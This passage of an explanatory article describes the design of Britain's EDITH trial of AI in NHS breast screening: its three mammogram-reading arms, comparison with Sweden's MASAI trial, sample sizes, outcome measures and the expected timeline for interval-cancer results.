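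The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three ways of reading mammograms. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day at each centre to one of them.

| | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI |
| AI triage | The AI first, then one person if the risk is low and two if it is high |

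Readers in the triage group will know the AI's result, as they did in MASAI. Any disagreement about recall will go to arbitration, and so will every mammogram with a very high score. In MASAI, the radiologists decided whether to recall women with very high scores, and they recalled about two in five of the women the AI flagged. In *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, NHS England quotes its clinical director for cancer promising that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

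EDITH should test the harm at low scores better than MASAI could. Each group will have about 220,000 women, four times as many as each group in MASAI. Britain invites women every three years, which also leaves more time for a missed cancer to become apparent. The researchers will count interval cancers and the cancers found at the next round, and will measure how readers' performance varies with the AI's threshold and the time they spend on a task. They will also run the competing AI systems on stored mammograms from the trial, which could show how women with low scores fared in the group that had two human readers.

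The researchers, however, will do the main analysis, which compares cancers found and women recalled, before they have the interval-cancer figures. They will call an AI pathway better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, according to the registration, and the researchers will do the final analysis once every woman has had a second screening or more than three years of follow-up. On that timetable, Britain will not have results on whether triage leads to more interval cancers until at least the end of 2031.
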